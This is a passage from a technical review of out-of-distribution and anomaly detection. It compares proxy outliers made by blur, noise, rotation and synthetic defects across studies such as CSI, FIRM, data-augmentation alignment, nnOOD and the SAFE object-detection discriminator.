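|---|---|
| Original | 5.63 |
| Blurred | 5.19 |
| With 5% noise | 5.65 |
| With 10% noise | 5.80 |
| With 15% noise | 6.05 |
| With 20% noise | 6.44 |

Blur lowered the error by 8%, and the strongest noise raised it by 14%. Removing the parallel part probably matters little, because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions is already almost perpendicular to any given image. The two alterations differ in their effect on fine detail, which noise adds and blur removes.

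Lu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Glow. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the house numbers completely reversed the order. They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but also report that the pixel variance rose by only 0.00004. That fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 255 brightness levels and far too little to see.

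An ordinary detector of this kind therefore already gives noisy images a high outlier score. Training it to reject noisy copies mostly reinforces what it already does, and smooth images can still get the lowest scores, as they did in the two-feature example from the theory section. The detector wrongly gives blurred copies low scores, so training it to reject them can correct the ranking. This is an inference from the scores, since Choi and Chung did not train a detector on noisy copies for comparison.

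The same reasoning suggests that blur has no special advantage in a detector without this blind spot. The results of Techapanurak and colleagues fit this, since most kinds of blur and noise, each used alone, improved their classifiers' detection by similar amounts.

Some researchers now try to correct the blind spot without training on altered copies. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, leaves the density model unchanged and perturbs the test images, perturbing an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. Perturbation lowers the density the model assigns to an image, so unfamiliar images lose more than familiar ones. The noise helps only because a separate measure of similarity determines how much each image receives.

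### Pushing altered copies away

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, used altered copies in contrastive learning, a way of training a network without labels. Its standard form makes two random variants of every image by cropping, mirroring and changing colours. The network turns each variant into a feature vector z, and training pulls the two variants of an image together while pushing them away from all other images. For a variant z with partner z⁺, the loss is

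−log [ exp( cos(z, z⁺)/τ ) / Σ exp( cos(z, z′)/τ ) ],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum runs over all the other vectors in the batch, including the partner.

CSI, short for contrasting shifted instances, adds copies of every image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each copy as a different image. Suppose a batch contained only the partner and one rotated copy, both with a cosine of 0.9. The loss would be log 2, or 0.69. If training lowers the rotated copy's cosine to 0, the loss falls to 0.15. To lower the loss, the network therefore has to represent an upright cat and a sideways cat differently. A second loss trains the network to identify each copy's rotation.

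The basic familiarity score of a new image is

max cos( z(x), z(xₘ) ) · ‖z(x)‖,

where the maximum runs over the training images xₘ. The length ‖z(x)‖ is included because contrastive training tends to give familiar images longer vectors. The full score adds up this quantity over all four rotations of the test image, together with the network's confidence in naming each rotation.

Tack and colleagues trained CSI on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested whether it could detect images from the other nine as novel. All the images come from the same collection, so the detector cannot rely on differences in resolution or compression. This makes the test a much better measure of semantic shift than testing CIFAR-10 against images of house numbers.

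### Which alteration to use

Tack and colleagues proposed a way to choose the alteration without any OOD images. They trained an ordinary contrastive network and measured, by AUROC, how well it could already tell altered copies from originals. They call this score the alteration's "OOD-ness". The table compares it with the final AUROC on novel classes, averaged over the ten detectors. The last column shows the results when training instead treated the altered copy as a variant of the same image and pulled their representations together.

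| Alteration | OOD-ness | Final AUROC, pushed away | Final AUROC, pulled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Blanking out a patch | 79.5% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| Shuffling patches | 83.8% | 90.7% | 73.1% |
| Rotation | 85.2% | 94.3% | 76.5% |

Every alteration helped when training pushed the copies away. Noise and blur each raised AUROC by just over a point, and rotation raised it by more than six. Ranking the alterations by OOD-ness correctly identifies the two best but is less reliable in the middle, where blanking out a patch looks more unusual than noise or blur but helps less. Adding noise or blur to the rotated copies raised AUROC by only another 0.3 points.

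OOD-ness can't be the only criterion, because an image of pure static would probably score very high but teach the network little about cats. Tack and colleagues also want the copies to remain meaningful, which their poster describes as "nearby, but not too nearby". The poster lists the choice of alteration as an open question.

The density-ratio argument probably explains why rotation works. Turning a picture by 90 degrees only moves its pixels, so the copy has the same colours and almost the same grain as the original. The network therefore can't rely on grain, as it can with noise or blur, and has to use other cues, such as a cat's legs usually being below its body.

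Rotation doesn't solve the hardest cases. The cat detector had an average AUROC of 86.4% but only 67.0% on dogs, and the deer detector had 69.0% on horses. Learning the normal orientation of cats evidently does little to help the detector distinguish them from dogs.

Tack and colleagues added class labels to CSI and got an AUROC of 90.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. An ordinary classifier got 86.2%, and contrastive training with labels but no rotated negatives got 88.3%. Graded labels on corrupted images had slightly lowered AUROC on this pair. Tack and colleagues also released corrected versions of the resized scene and object collections (discussed in a later section).

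### The reversal on textures

Tack and colleagues trained detectors on a collection of textures and used photographs of textiles as the novel images. A close-up of gravel or woven cloth has no right way up, and the OOD-ness of rotation on these textures was 50.6%, almost exactly chance, compared with 75.7% for noise.

| Negatives in training (textures are familiar) | AUROC on textiles |
|---|---|
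| None | 70.3% |
| Rotated copies | 65.9% |
| Noisy copies | 80.1% |

Noise raised the score by ten points here, and rotation lowered it by four. In another test, with everyday objects as the novel images, rotation lowered AUROC on the same textures from 92.9% to 65.4%. When a rotated texture is still a normal texture, treating it as an outlier forces the network to separate images that belong together. Noise probably works better because textures differ largely in their grain.

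This time the OOD-ness measure predicted the best alteration, so it is useful as a quick first check. An alteration that scores near 50% has produced images that still look in-distribution and should not supply negatives. A high score is less informative, as the results for blanked-out patches on CIFAR-10 show. The next section covers studies that test the match between corruption and anomaly more systematically by varying both.

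### One-class detectors since 2025

Recent one-class methods still train on altered copies as negatives, but the alterations are mostly rotations and artificial defects. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIRM, which pulls all normal images together and pushes rotated copies away. It also pushes the altered copies of different images away from each other. In the one-class test on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 94.3% for CSI, 95.4% for FIRM with rotated copies, and 97.6% for FIRM with real photographs added as outliers. On 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, the figures were 89.6%, 91.0% and 94.7%. On greyscale images of clothing, however, adding real outliers lowered AUROC from 96.8% to 96.2%.

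When Lunardi and colleagues pulled all rotated copies together into a single outlier group instead of keeping them apart, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.4% to 86.5% under the same simple score. In a test on cats and dogs, with each in turn as the normal class and the other as novel, it fell from 90.4% to 58.2%. They argue that real anomalies differ widely, and that a network loses this variety when it squeezes its examples into one group.

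For photographs of industrial products, where the anomalies are scratches, dents and missing parts, FIRM trains on artificial defects. Its best version, which uses a diffusion model to paint the defects into small regions of the object, reached an average AUROC of 99.2%. PatchCore, an older method, reached 99.0% without artificial defects, so they are not essential on this benchmark.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2026) evaluates an older contrastive method, DROC, for finding rare cancer cells after training only on normal cells. DROC strongly alters the shape and appearance of normal cells to create "pseudo-abnormal" copies, which training pushes away from the originals.

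*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) treats blur, noise and compression as variation the detector should ignore, rather than as stand-in outliers. It trains a classifier to separate normal images from synthetic anomalies and applies these corruptions to both groups. A blurred image is then as likely to be normal as anomalous, so detecting blur does not help the classifier. The CSI results suggest that training a detector to ignore blur does little harm, since pulling blurred copies towards their originals left AUROC at 88.0%, though doing the same with noise lowered it by more than two points.

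*Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026), a survey, describes the two uses as opposites because one makes a detector insensitive to an alteration and the other makes it sensitive. It also notes that in all methods with artificial anomalies, researchers have difficulty checking whether the anomalies are realistic. This becomes harder as the anomalies become more meaningful. Anyone can confirm that an image is blurred, but only a pathologist can judge whether an altered cell resembles a cancerous one.

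## Studies that vary the corruption and the anomaly together

Rotated copies gave CSI its best results on everyday objects and its worst on textures, so the right alteration depends on the anomaly. Most papers test only a few alterations on a few kinds of anomaly, so they can't show how far this dependence goes. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) tested 13 alterations with three detectors on 420 tasks.

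| Group | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Geometric | rotation; upside-down flip; random crop; rotation, flip and shift combined |
| Local | blacking out a patch; copying a patch to another place; copying a thin strip |
| Pixel by pixel | Gaussian blur; Gaussian noise; setting 20% of pixels to zero |
| Colour | inversion; random colour changes |
| Mixed | crop, mirroring, colour changes, greyscale and blur combined |

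In 360 of the tasks, one class is normal and another class from the same dataset is the anomaly. Four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10) have ten classes each, which gives 90 ordered pairs per dataset. In the other 60 tasks, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies by blacking out a patch, flipping the image or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly how each anomaly arose.

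The first detector, a denoising autoencoder, learns to restore the original image x from its altered copy x′. It minimises the sum of ‖f(x′) − x‖² and gives a new image the score ‖f(x) − x‖². The second, DeepSAD, keeps normal images near a centre c in feature space and pushes altered copies away by minimising the sum of

‖f(x) − c‖ + 1/‖f(x′) − c‖.

Its outlier score is the squared distance from c. The third is a classifier that predicts which version of an alteration was applied to an image, such as one of four rotations, and gives a high outlier score when the prediction is wrong. The first two have counterparts that train only on normal images, so a comparison can show whether altered copies make detection worse.

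### When the proxy matches the anomaly

Yoo and colleagues rate the alignment between proxy and anomaly as perfect if the same operation produces both, and as high if the two operations belong to the same group. The table gives the denoising autoencoder's AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Alteration in training | Blacked-out patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out patch | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
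| Flip | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| Inverted colours | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% | 69.0% |
| Rotation, flip and shift | 81.3% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 62.1% |

For each of the three artificial anomalies, the matching alteration works best for all three detectors. For new classes, the best of these four alterations depends on the detector. The flip was best for this detector, colour inversion for DeepSAD, and the geometric mix for the classifier, which reached 86.3%.

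The autoencoder's reconstructions show why a match helps. A network that has learned to turn flipped cars upright will also turn a flipped test car upright, and the large difference between input and output exposes the anomaly. A corruption can also match a natural anomaly. When sixes were the normal house numbers and nines were the anomaly, training on rotated sixes raised AUROC from 54.9% to 90.3%, because the network turned nines into sixes.

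The strength of the corruption matters as well as its type. The blacked-out patches in the test images averaged about 20% of the image's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width improved the autoencoder, while training with patches of 60% or more made it worse than one trained without patches.

### When the proxy does not match

Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that a detector does well, as expected, on the anomaly it trained on, so the mismatches are more informative. When the anomaly was a blacked-out patch, nine of the 13 alterations, including noise, made the autoencoder significantly worse than a plain one, and only the three local alterations helped.

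But a mismatch is not always harmful. When the anomaly was a flipped image, nine alterations improved the autoencoder and none made it significantly worse. Even blacked-out patches helped. So Yoo and colleagues go too far in claiming that a plain detector does better whenever alignment is poor.

On the 360 tasks with new classes, rotation and flipping worked best for both detectors that have a plain counterpart. Blur made both worse overall, and noise improved only the autoencoder. On handwritten digits, nine of the 13 alterations made DeepSAD worse and only rotation helped. In Techapanurak and colleagues' tests of single corruptions, blur and noise had each brought small gains, but most of the novel images in those tests came from other datasets.

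Average performance can also improve while detection of some anomalies gets worse. With aeroplanes as the normal class, rotated copies helped DeepSAD detect birds, frogs and deer but made it worse at detecting cars and trucks, which the plain detector had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues suggest that cars and trucks stand out because their pictures include ground, and that rotated aeroplanes make the detector rely on other differences.

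Nobody knows which operation would turn one class into another, so for new classes Yoo and colleagues estimated alignment by distance. They passed 256 altered images a and 256 anomalies b through φ, a network trained on ImageNet, and computed the maximum mean discrepancy,

Σ k(a, a′) + Σ k(b, b′) − 2 Σ k(a, b), with k(a, b) = ( φ(a)·φ(b)/h + 1 )³,

where h is the number of features. The result is small when images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set. Averaged over the four datasets, it was 1.04 for rotated images, 1.23 for unaltered normal images, 1.27 for blurred ones and 2.11 for noisy ones. On this measure, blur and noise take normal images further from the new class.

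However, the measure is a poor guide to individual cases. On CIFAR-10, rotated images (0.267) were no closer to the anomalies than unaltered ones (0.265), yet rotation was the best alteration for both detectors. Noisy images were the furthest away on average and still improved the autoencoder. Calculating the measure also requires known anomalies, which the detector's user doesn't have.

### The cherry-picking charge

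Yoo and colleagues accuse researchers of cherry-picking alterations to suit the labelled anomalies in their test sets. They say this creates an "illusion" that training on self-made anomalies works everywhere.

They cite an earlier paper on detecting defects in industrial products, which reported an average AUROC of 90.9% with copied patches and 73.1% with rotation, whereas other researchers had found geometric alterations better for detecting new classes. They also cite a 2022 study by Ding and colleagues that compared three alterations and two outside datasets. That study used the best alteration in most of its comparisons with rival methods, but used outside medical images for three medical datasets. They also point out that tests of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 have used 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains CIFAR-10, and that tests on ImageNet have used a larger version of ImageNet.

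These cases show that the choice of corruption matters and that researchers change it from test to test. They don't show how far published scores would fall if everyone had to fix the choice in advance, and Yoo and colleagues do not estimate this. Some choices are fair. For example, an engineer who expects scratches can choose small patches without seeing any test images. The criticism is strongest where researchers chose with access to the test anomalies, as Choi and Chung did for the strength of their blur. Salehi and colleagues accept the alignment finding in their survey and list the choice of training task among the field's core challenges.

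### Tuning the alteration on unlabelled data

The same group soon proposed a remedy. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adjust the alteration to a set of unlabelled images that contains both normal images and anomalies. If the altered copies resemble the anomalies, then normal images and altered copies together should resemble the unlabelled set. The method measures this with the loss

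½ · mean of [ ‖z − μ‖ + ‖z − μ′‖ ],

where z is the feature vector of an unlabelled image, μ is the average for normal training images and μ′ the average for their altered copies. The sum of the two distances is smallest when z lies on the line between the averages, so a group of anomalies far from that line keeps the loss high. The program first rescales the features to a fixed overall spread, because otherwise it could lower the loss by shrinking all of them towards one point.

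Training alternates between improving the detector on the current alteration and changing the alteration to lower the loss, taking into account how that change affects the detector. This requires an alteration that varies smoothly. For defects, the program darkens an oval patch in a random place, with three adjustable numbers for its size, shape and tilt. For new classes, it adjusts an angle of rotation.

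The tuned detector beat one with randomly chosen angles on 16 of 18 pairs of house-number digits. For sixes against nines, it learned a rotation of 180 degrees and reached 94.4%, compared with 81.7% for random angles. The results on 23 kinds of defect in cables, carpets, grids and tiles were less convincing. Average AUROC was 72% with tuned patches, 68% with patches whose shape changed at random during training, and 61% for a plain autoencoder. Tuned patches beat random ones on only 13 of the 23 defects, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

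Tuning can't find an alteration outside the family it searches. Oil stains are brighter than the tile around them, but the program can only darken, and AUROC was 55% with tuning and 84% with random patches. For metal fragments on carpet, AUROC was 8%, so the detector nearly always ranked contaminated carpet as more normal than clean carpet. The plain autoencoder did no better on the metal fragments.

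The method also relies on strong assumptions about the unlabelled data. The data must contain the anomalies the user wants to catch, and if these are very rare, they will hardly affect an average over the whole set. Each test used a single kind of anomaly, whereas a factory's rejects may include several that need different alterations. The normal images must also come from the same source as the training data. If someone has changed the camera since the training images were taken, the program could learn to imitate the new camera and treat its pictures as anomalies. In *TSA on AutoPilot*, Deforce, Lee and colleagues extend self-tuning to time series, where anomalies include spikes and shifts in trend.

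### Guarding against the artificial task

Medical researchers often have no suitable set of anomalies to tune on. Their detectors learn to mark artificial anomalies in healthy scans, and the longer they train, the more they may specialise in artefacts of the process that creates those anomalies. In *nnOOD*, Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2022) limit this by ending training when the detector's average precision on fresh artificial anomalies reaches 0.875. Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

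They trained on healthy chest X-rays, separately for men and women, and tested on X-rays with disease. AUROC here is per pixel.

| Artificial anomaly | Passes before stopping | AUROC, men | AUROC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch copied within the image (CutPaste) | 27 | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Resized patches from another image, blended in (NSA) | 89 | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Patch from the same place in another image, partly transparent (FPI) | 273 | 51.5% | 49.0% |
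| The same, with blended edges (PII) | 313 | 55.4% | 61.5% |

CutPaste, which scored 90.9% on industrial defects, did no better than chance on X-rays. Baugh and colleagues point out that real disease seldom has the sharp edges of a pasted patch. Training on a harder task did not necessarily give better results, since the blended patches that took longest to learn performed much worse than those that took 89 passes. The study does not compare training with and without early stopping, so the benefit of early stopping is unknown.

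A detector may score well on the kinds of artificial anomaly it trained on only because it has learned their artefacts. In *Many tasks make light work*, Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023) therefore validate on kinds the detector has not trained on. They use five kinds: patches blended in from similar scans, patches blended in from unrelated images, tissue pulled towards a point, tissue pushed away from a point, and a smooth change in brightness. Each model trains on some of these, and its performance on the rest determines when training stops. The final detector averages the predictions of five or ten models trained on different combinations.

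The table gives average precision as a percentage, per pixel for brain tumours and per image for chest X-rays.

| Kinds in training / held out | Tumours, single model | Tumours, all models | X-rays, single model | X-rays, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | 46.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| 2 / 3 | 42.8 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| 3 / 2 | 37.9 | 63.7 | 78.7 | 80.4 |
| 4 / 1 | 36.1 | 52.5 | 79.2 | 80.5 |

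The best earlier method in the comparison scored 48.3 on tumours, and NSA with its fixed training schedule scored 65.8 on X-rays. The improvements over these scores are large, but held-out validation may not account for most of them. On tumours, a single model did slightly worse on average than the earlier method, and combining five models added 29 points. The anomalies were also new, and no experiment changed only the validation.

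The best number of anomaly kinds to train on also differed between the two datasets. On the brain scans, one kind worked best. Baugh and colleagues suggest that more variety made the detector sensitive to any irregularity, including the difference between the research scans used for training and the hospital scans used for testing. The X-ray data had no such difference, and single models improved when trained on more kinds.

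### Can varied noise cover everything?

Dai, Hwang and Fan (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data Using Noise Evaluation*, take the opposite view that nobody needs to guess the anomaly if the noise is varied enough. They argue that hard anomalies, the ones close to normal data, are just normal records with some deviation added, so sufficiently diverse noise will include them.

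Their network h receives a row of d numbers and estimates how much noise each one contains. With ε as the added noise, it minimises

Σ ‖h(x)‖² + Σ ‖h(x + ε) − |ε|‖²,

and the outlier score is the largest of the d estimates. The program adds noise to half, 80% or all of the columns and varies its strength from column to column, up to twice the column's standard deviation.

The method achieved an average AUROC of about 92% on 25 datasets, higher than all 12 methods it was compared with. The simplest of these, a score based on the distance to the nearest normal records, came close at 90% without using any proxies. On a dataset called "speech", the method scored only 57–58%, though none of the others exceeded 58%.

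The rest of the evidence supports alignment more than variety. The main results used only Gaussian noise. The best noise level was around one standard deviation, and weaker and stronger noise did worse. Uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise, but flipping the signs of values or replacing them with extremes worked poorly. If variety were enough, the type and strength of the corruption should matter less.

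The theory from Dai and colleagues depends on the same condition. They bound the error on hard anomalies by the error on noisy data plus, among other terms, half the divergence between the noisy data and the anomalies. The bound is useful only if that divergence is small, and nobody can measure it without anomalies. For easy anomalies, they assume that the score changes at least in proportion to the distance from normal data, which is close to assuming that the detector works.

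Like Hafner and colleagues' results on flight data, success on tables may not carry over to image pixels. Dai and colleagues suggest applying their method to features from a pretrained image network but have not tested this.

### Choosing without knowing the anomaly

A practitioner who has never seen the anomaly may still know how one could arise and can choose a corruption to match. Small local changes may suit scratches and stains, while rotation may suit a new kind of object if the normal images have a fixed upright position. Blur alone is a poor default for new objects. Even a well-informed guess can fail. Tao and Choi (2026) warn in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* that artificial defects may not match the physical processes that cause scratches, dents or soldering faults.

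It is therefore sensible to run a detector trained only on normal images alongside the one trained on proxies, which may miss anomalies that the other finds easily. Practitioners can also make several very different kinds of proxy and hold some back for validation. A detector that fails on the held-back kinds has probably learned the artefacts of its training proxies, but success is weaker evidence, because the real anomaly may not resemble any of them.

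Once in use, the system will collect unlabelled images, some of which may be real anomalies. Checking even a few dozen of the highest-scoring images by hand would show whether the detector is finding faults or only changes in lighting. Any faults found this way would be a better basis for choosing the next proxies than guesswork.

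## Experiments that add a small detector to a finished network

Most of the studies so far trained the main network on the proxies. A company that has already trained and tested a network may not want to change it, and can instead train only the separate discriminator described in the first section. The main experiments with this design are in object detection, where one photograph can contain many objects and each needs its own outlier score.

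Most of these experiments use the object detector Faster R-CNN. Its backbone, usually a standard image network called ResNet-50, turns the photograph into feature maps, which are coarse grids with a list of numbers in each cell. Later stages propose boxes that may contain an object and give each box a class and a confidence. An object from outside the training classes can still get a box and a confident label. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that Faster R-CNN labelled as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

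### One row of numbers per object

In *Noisy Inliers Make Great Outliers*, Wilson and colleagues proposed that a proxy need only be a slightly perturbed familiar image. Their training procedure has five steps:

1. Run the finished object detector on a clean training photograph and keep its boxes.
2. For each box, cut the matching region out of a layer's feature map and reduce it to one number per channel. A layer with 256 channels gives 256 numbers, whatever the size of the box.
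3. Join the numbers from all the chosen layers into one row.
4. Add noise to the photograph, run it through the backbone again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the boxes from the clean version.
5. Train the discriminator to output 0 for clean rows and 1 for noisy ones.

Reusing the clean boxes matters because noise could shift a box or make the object detector miss the object. With the same boxes, every object appears once clean and once noisy, at the same size and position, so its class doesn't help distinguish the two groups, just as content dropped out of the density ratio in the theory section.

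Wilson and colleagues added the noise either to the whole image or only inside one box. Noise on the whole image also changes the background, which affects the object's features because deep layers combine information from well beyond the box. Noise inside the box leaves the surroundings clean but creates an edge where the noise stops, which the discriminator could in principle learn to recognise.

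### Results with random noise

The standard benchmark uses two datasets as familiar data, PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes) and BDD100K (street scenes filmed from cars). The OOD images come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, with any images that contain familiar classes removed. Each box counts as familiar or OOD according to the image it comes from.

With PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the OOD data, the noise-trained discriminator had an FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 51.3% for VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), the best earlier method. The discriminator therefore accepted about half as many unfamiliar objects as VOS. It also required no retraining of the object detector, whereas VOS retrains the detector with artificial outliers drawn from the sparse edges of each class's features.

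As the noise got stronger, performance first rose and then fell. Wilson and colleagues also compared noise with other ways of making proxies. On MS-COCO, noise gave an AUROC of about 77% to 83%, and shuffled pixels gave 68% to 74%. Filling the region with a solid colour gave results near or below chance.

These results fit the idea that proxies should stay close to the familiar data. A solid colour leaves nothing of the object, so the discriminator can recognise it easily without learning where familiar features end. An AUROC below 50% also matches the two-feature example's prediction for novel objects that differ from familiar ones in the opposite direction to the proxies. Solid patches are perfectly smooth, so a discriminator trained on them may rate a busy, unfamiliar object as especially normal. But the comparison doesn't control for the strength of the alterations, so it can't separate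 the effect of the type of damage from the effect of the amount.

### Gradients instead of random noise

The revised version of the paper, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, changed both the perturbation and the layers. The new perturbation is

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓJ ),

where J is the object detector's training loss on the image and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. With ε = 8, every pixel value moves up or down by eight brightness levels, in whichever direction increases the loss. Regmi's proxies also use a gradient, but they raise the network's confidence in the true class, whereas this perturbation makes the network's predictions worse.

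The second change was to collect features from only four layers instead of 64. In a standard ResNet-50, this reduces the features for each object from 28,879 numbers to 3,840. Wilson and colleagues chose layers that combine a residual connection with batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which tends to preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. If a channel had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, a value of 4 is (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4 standard deviations above average. An unfamiliar object can produce many such extreme values.

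The case for the residual connection rests on a condition for well-behaved features,

L₁ · d(x, x*) ≤ d( f(x), f(x*) ) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x*),

where d measures the distance between two images or between their features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The left-hand inequality, called sensitivity, prevents the network from giving two different images the same features. Earlier work had found that residual connections encourage it. However, sensitivity in this sense applies to any change in the pixels, whether it comes from a new object or a new camera.

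The supplement to *SAFE* tests random noise on the same four layers. Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Familiar data | OOD images | VOS | Random noise | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 85.2% / 51.3% | 90.2% / 24.4% | 92.3% / 20.1% |
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 88.7% / 47.5% | 79.9% / 50.0% | 80.3% / 47.4% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 88.5% / 35.5% | 94.1% / 19.6% | 94.6% / 16.0% |
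| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 86.9% / 44.3% | 88.4% / 35.6% | 89.0% / 32.6% |

Random noise did nearly as well as the gradient, with an AUROC at most about two points lower. On PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, FPR95 was 27.5% in the first paper, 24.4% with noise on the four layers and 20.1% with the gradient. Each change seems to have helped a little, though the two papers may differ in other details.

For both perturbations, detection again improved and then worsened as strength increased. Random noise worked best when each pixel moved by a random amount of up to about 25 to 35 levels, and the gradient perturbation worked best with ε between 4 and 8. Wilson and colleagues describe the best proxies as visually indistinguishable from the originals, and found that visible perturbations worked less well. They suggest that the discriminator can't separate very weakly perturbed images from clean ones, while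 very strong perturbations destroy too much of the content.

They measured these curves on the OOD test sets, so the best scores are probably a little optimistic. This hardly matters on BDD100K, where any ε from 1 to 20 beat VOS on average. But the best ε may not carry over to another network, and they used ε = 1 for a second backbone, RegNetX.

The evidence for the four special layers is also mixed. Wilson and colleagues trained discriminators on other sets of layers, with PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data.

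| Layers | AUROC, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random layers | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| The 12 other residual connections | 91.3% | 81.9% |
| All 60 other layers | 89.9% | 81.3% |
| The four SAFE layers | 92.3% | 80.3% |

The four layers did slightly better than all the others combined on OpenImages and slightly worse on MS-COCO. Their clearest advantage is a much smaller discriminator.

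### The gap between OpenImages and MS-COCO

On PASCAL-VOC, SAFE beats VOS by seven points of AUROC when the unfamiliar objects come from OpenImages but loses by more than eight when they come from MS-COCO. The two methods have almost the same FPR95 on MS-COCO. SAFE catches 52.6% of the unfamiliar objects there, and each of these outscores at least 95% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC of 80.3% implies that the objects it misses outscore only about 60% of the familiar ones on average, compared with about 80% for VOS. SAFE therefore detects about half of the unfamiliar objects easily but separates the rest from familiar ones only slightly better than chance.

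VOS does better on MS-COCO than on OpenImages, so MS-COCO isn't simply the harder test. SAFE does better on OpenImages with more than one object detector. On Deformable DETR, which has a different design but the same ResNet-50 backbone, its AUROC was 96.7% on OpenImages and 78.9% on MS-COCO. The gap was smaller with RegNetX in Faster R-CNN, where the AUROCs were 94.4% and 87.0%. Something about the OpenImages pictures seems to make them easy for this kind of discriminator.

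### Problems with the benchmark

Later researchers found that the benchmark does not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports people in the OOD images, and dining tables in pictures whose labels list only the cutlery and food. Both are familiar classes. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 13% of the objects detected in the OOD images belong to familiar classes. The familiar images in turn contain unlabelled penguins and camels.

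These errors mostly make good detectors look worse than they are. If 13% of the "unfamiliar" objects are really familiar, a perfect novelty detector would accept 95% of those as familiar, giving an FPR95 of about 12%. On Deformable DETR, SAFE had an FPR95 of only 9.0% for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages. This is weak evidence that SAFE also flags familiar objects when they appear in OpenImages pictures, since the overlap in that set may be smaller than 13%.

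*Proto-OOD* (2024) filtered out incorrect predictions before calculating the false positive rate, but did not change the images. SAFE still came first on OpenImages. Because the familiar and unfamiliar objects still come from different collections, this change can't show whether a discriminator responds to the objects or to the rest of the picture.

The benchmark also leaves out objects that the detector never boxes. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so the published scores for that pairing describe only the other 41%. When they counted labelled unknown objects instead of boxes, the methods they tested correctly identified about 14% of the objects most similar to the familiar classes and 3% to 9% of the least similar. They did not test SAFE, but it has the same limitation because it only scores boxes that the object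 detector has already drawn.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, avoid this limitation by retraining the network instead of keeping it fixed. They use an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as a penguin, into street scenes, and train the object detector to find them as an extra class. On a test with 557 road obstacles, their detector found 474 and VOS found 16. An object detector trained without outliers found 142 when they counted all its predictions as unknown objects. The retrained detector's average precision on familiar classes was slightly lower, at 40.6% compared with 42.2% for the detector trained without outliers.

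Wu and colleagues also retrain the object detector, but teach it to treat unfamiliar objects as background. Combined with an OOD filter, this removed up to 91% of the false detections on OOD images. The method suits a system that must not mistake a camel for a car, but it doesn't report the camel as an unknown object, which a driver would want to know about.

### Boxes without an object

Lee and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the object. For each detected object, they placed a box of the same size elsewhere in the same picture, overlapping no detection. A score that responds only to objects should not separate these background boxes by dataset, so its AUROC on them should be 50%. The table shows how far the AUROC on background boxes is from 50%, in points, next to the AUROC on detected objects. PLUM, Lee and colleagues' own method, trains without proxies.

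| Familiar data | OOD images | SAFE, background | SAFE, objects | PLUM, background | PLUM, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 20.7 | 78.6% | 5.3 | 91.5% |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 39.3 | 90.7% | 23.5 | 94.5% |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 43.3 | 92.0% | 3.7 | 95.1% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 43.5 | 95.3% | 5.9 | 97.5% |

SAFE separates the datasets almost as well on background boxes as on boxes that contain objects. Its AUROC on background boxes is 71%, 89%, 93% and 94%, assuming its background scores err in the same direction as its object scores, which is likely. The better SAFE separates the backgrounds of two datasets, the better it does on their objects, which probably explains much of the gap between OpenImages and MS-COCO.

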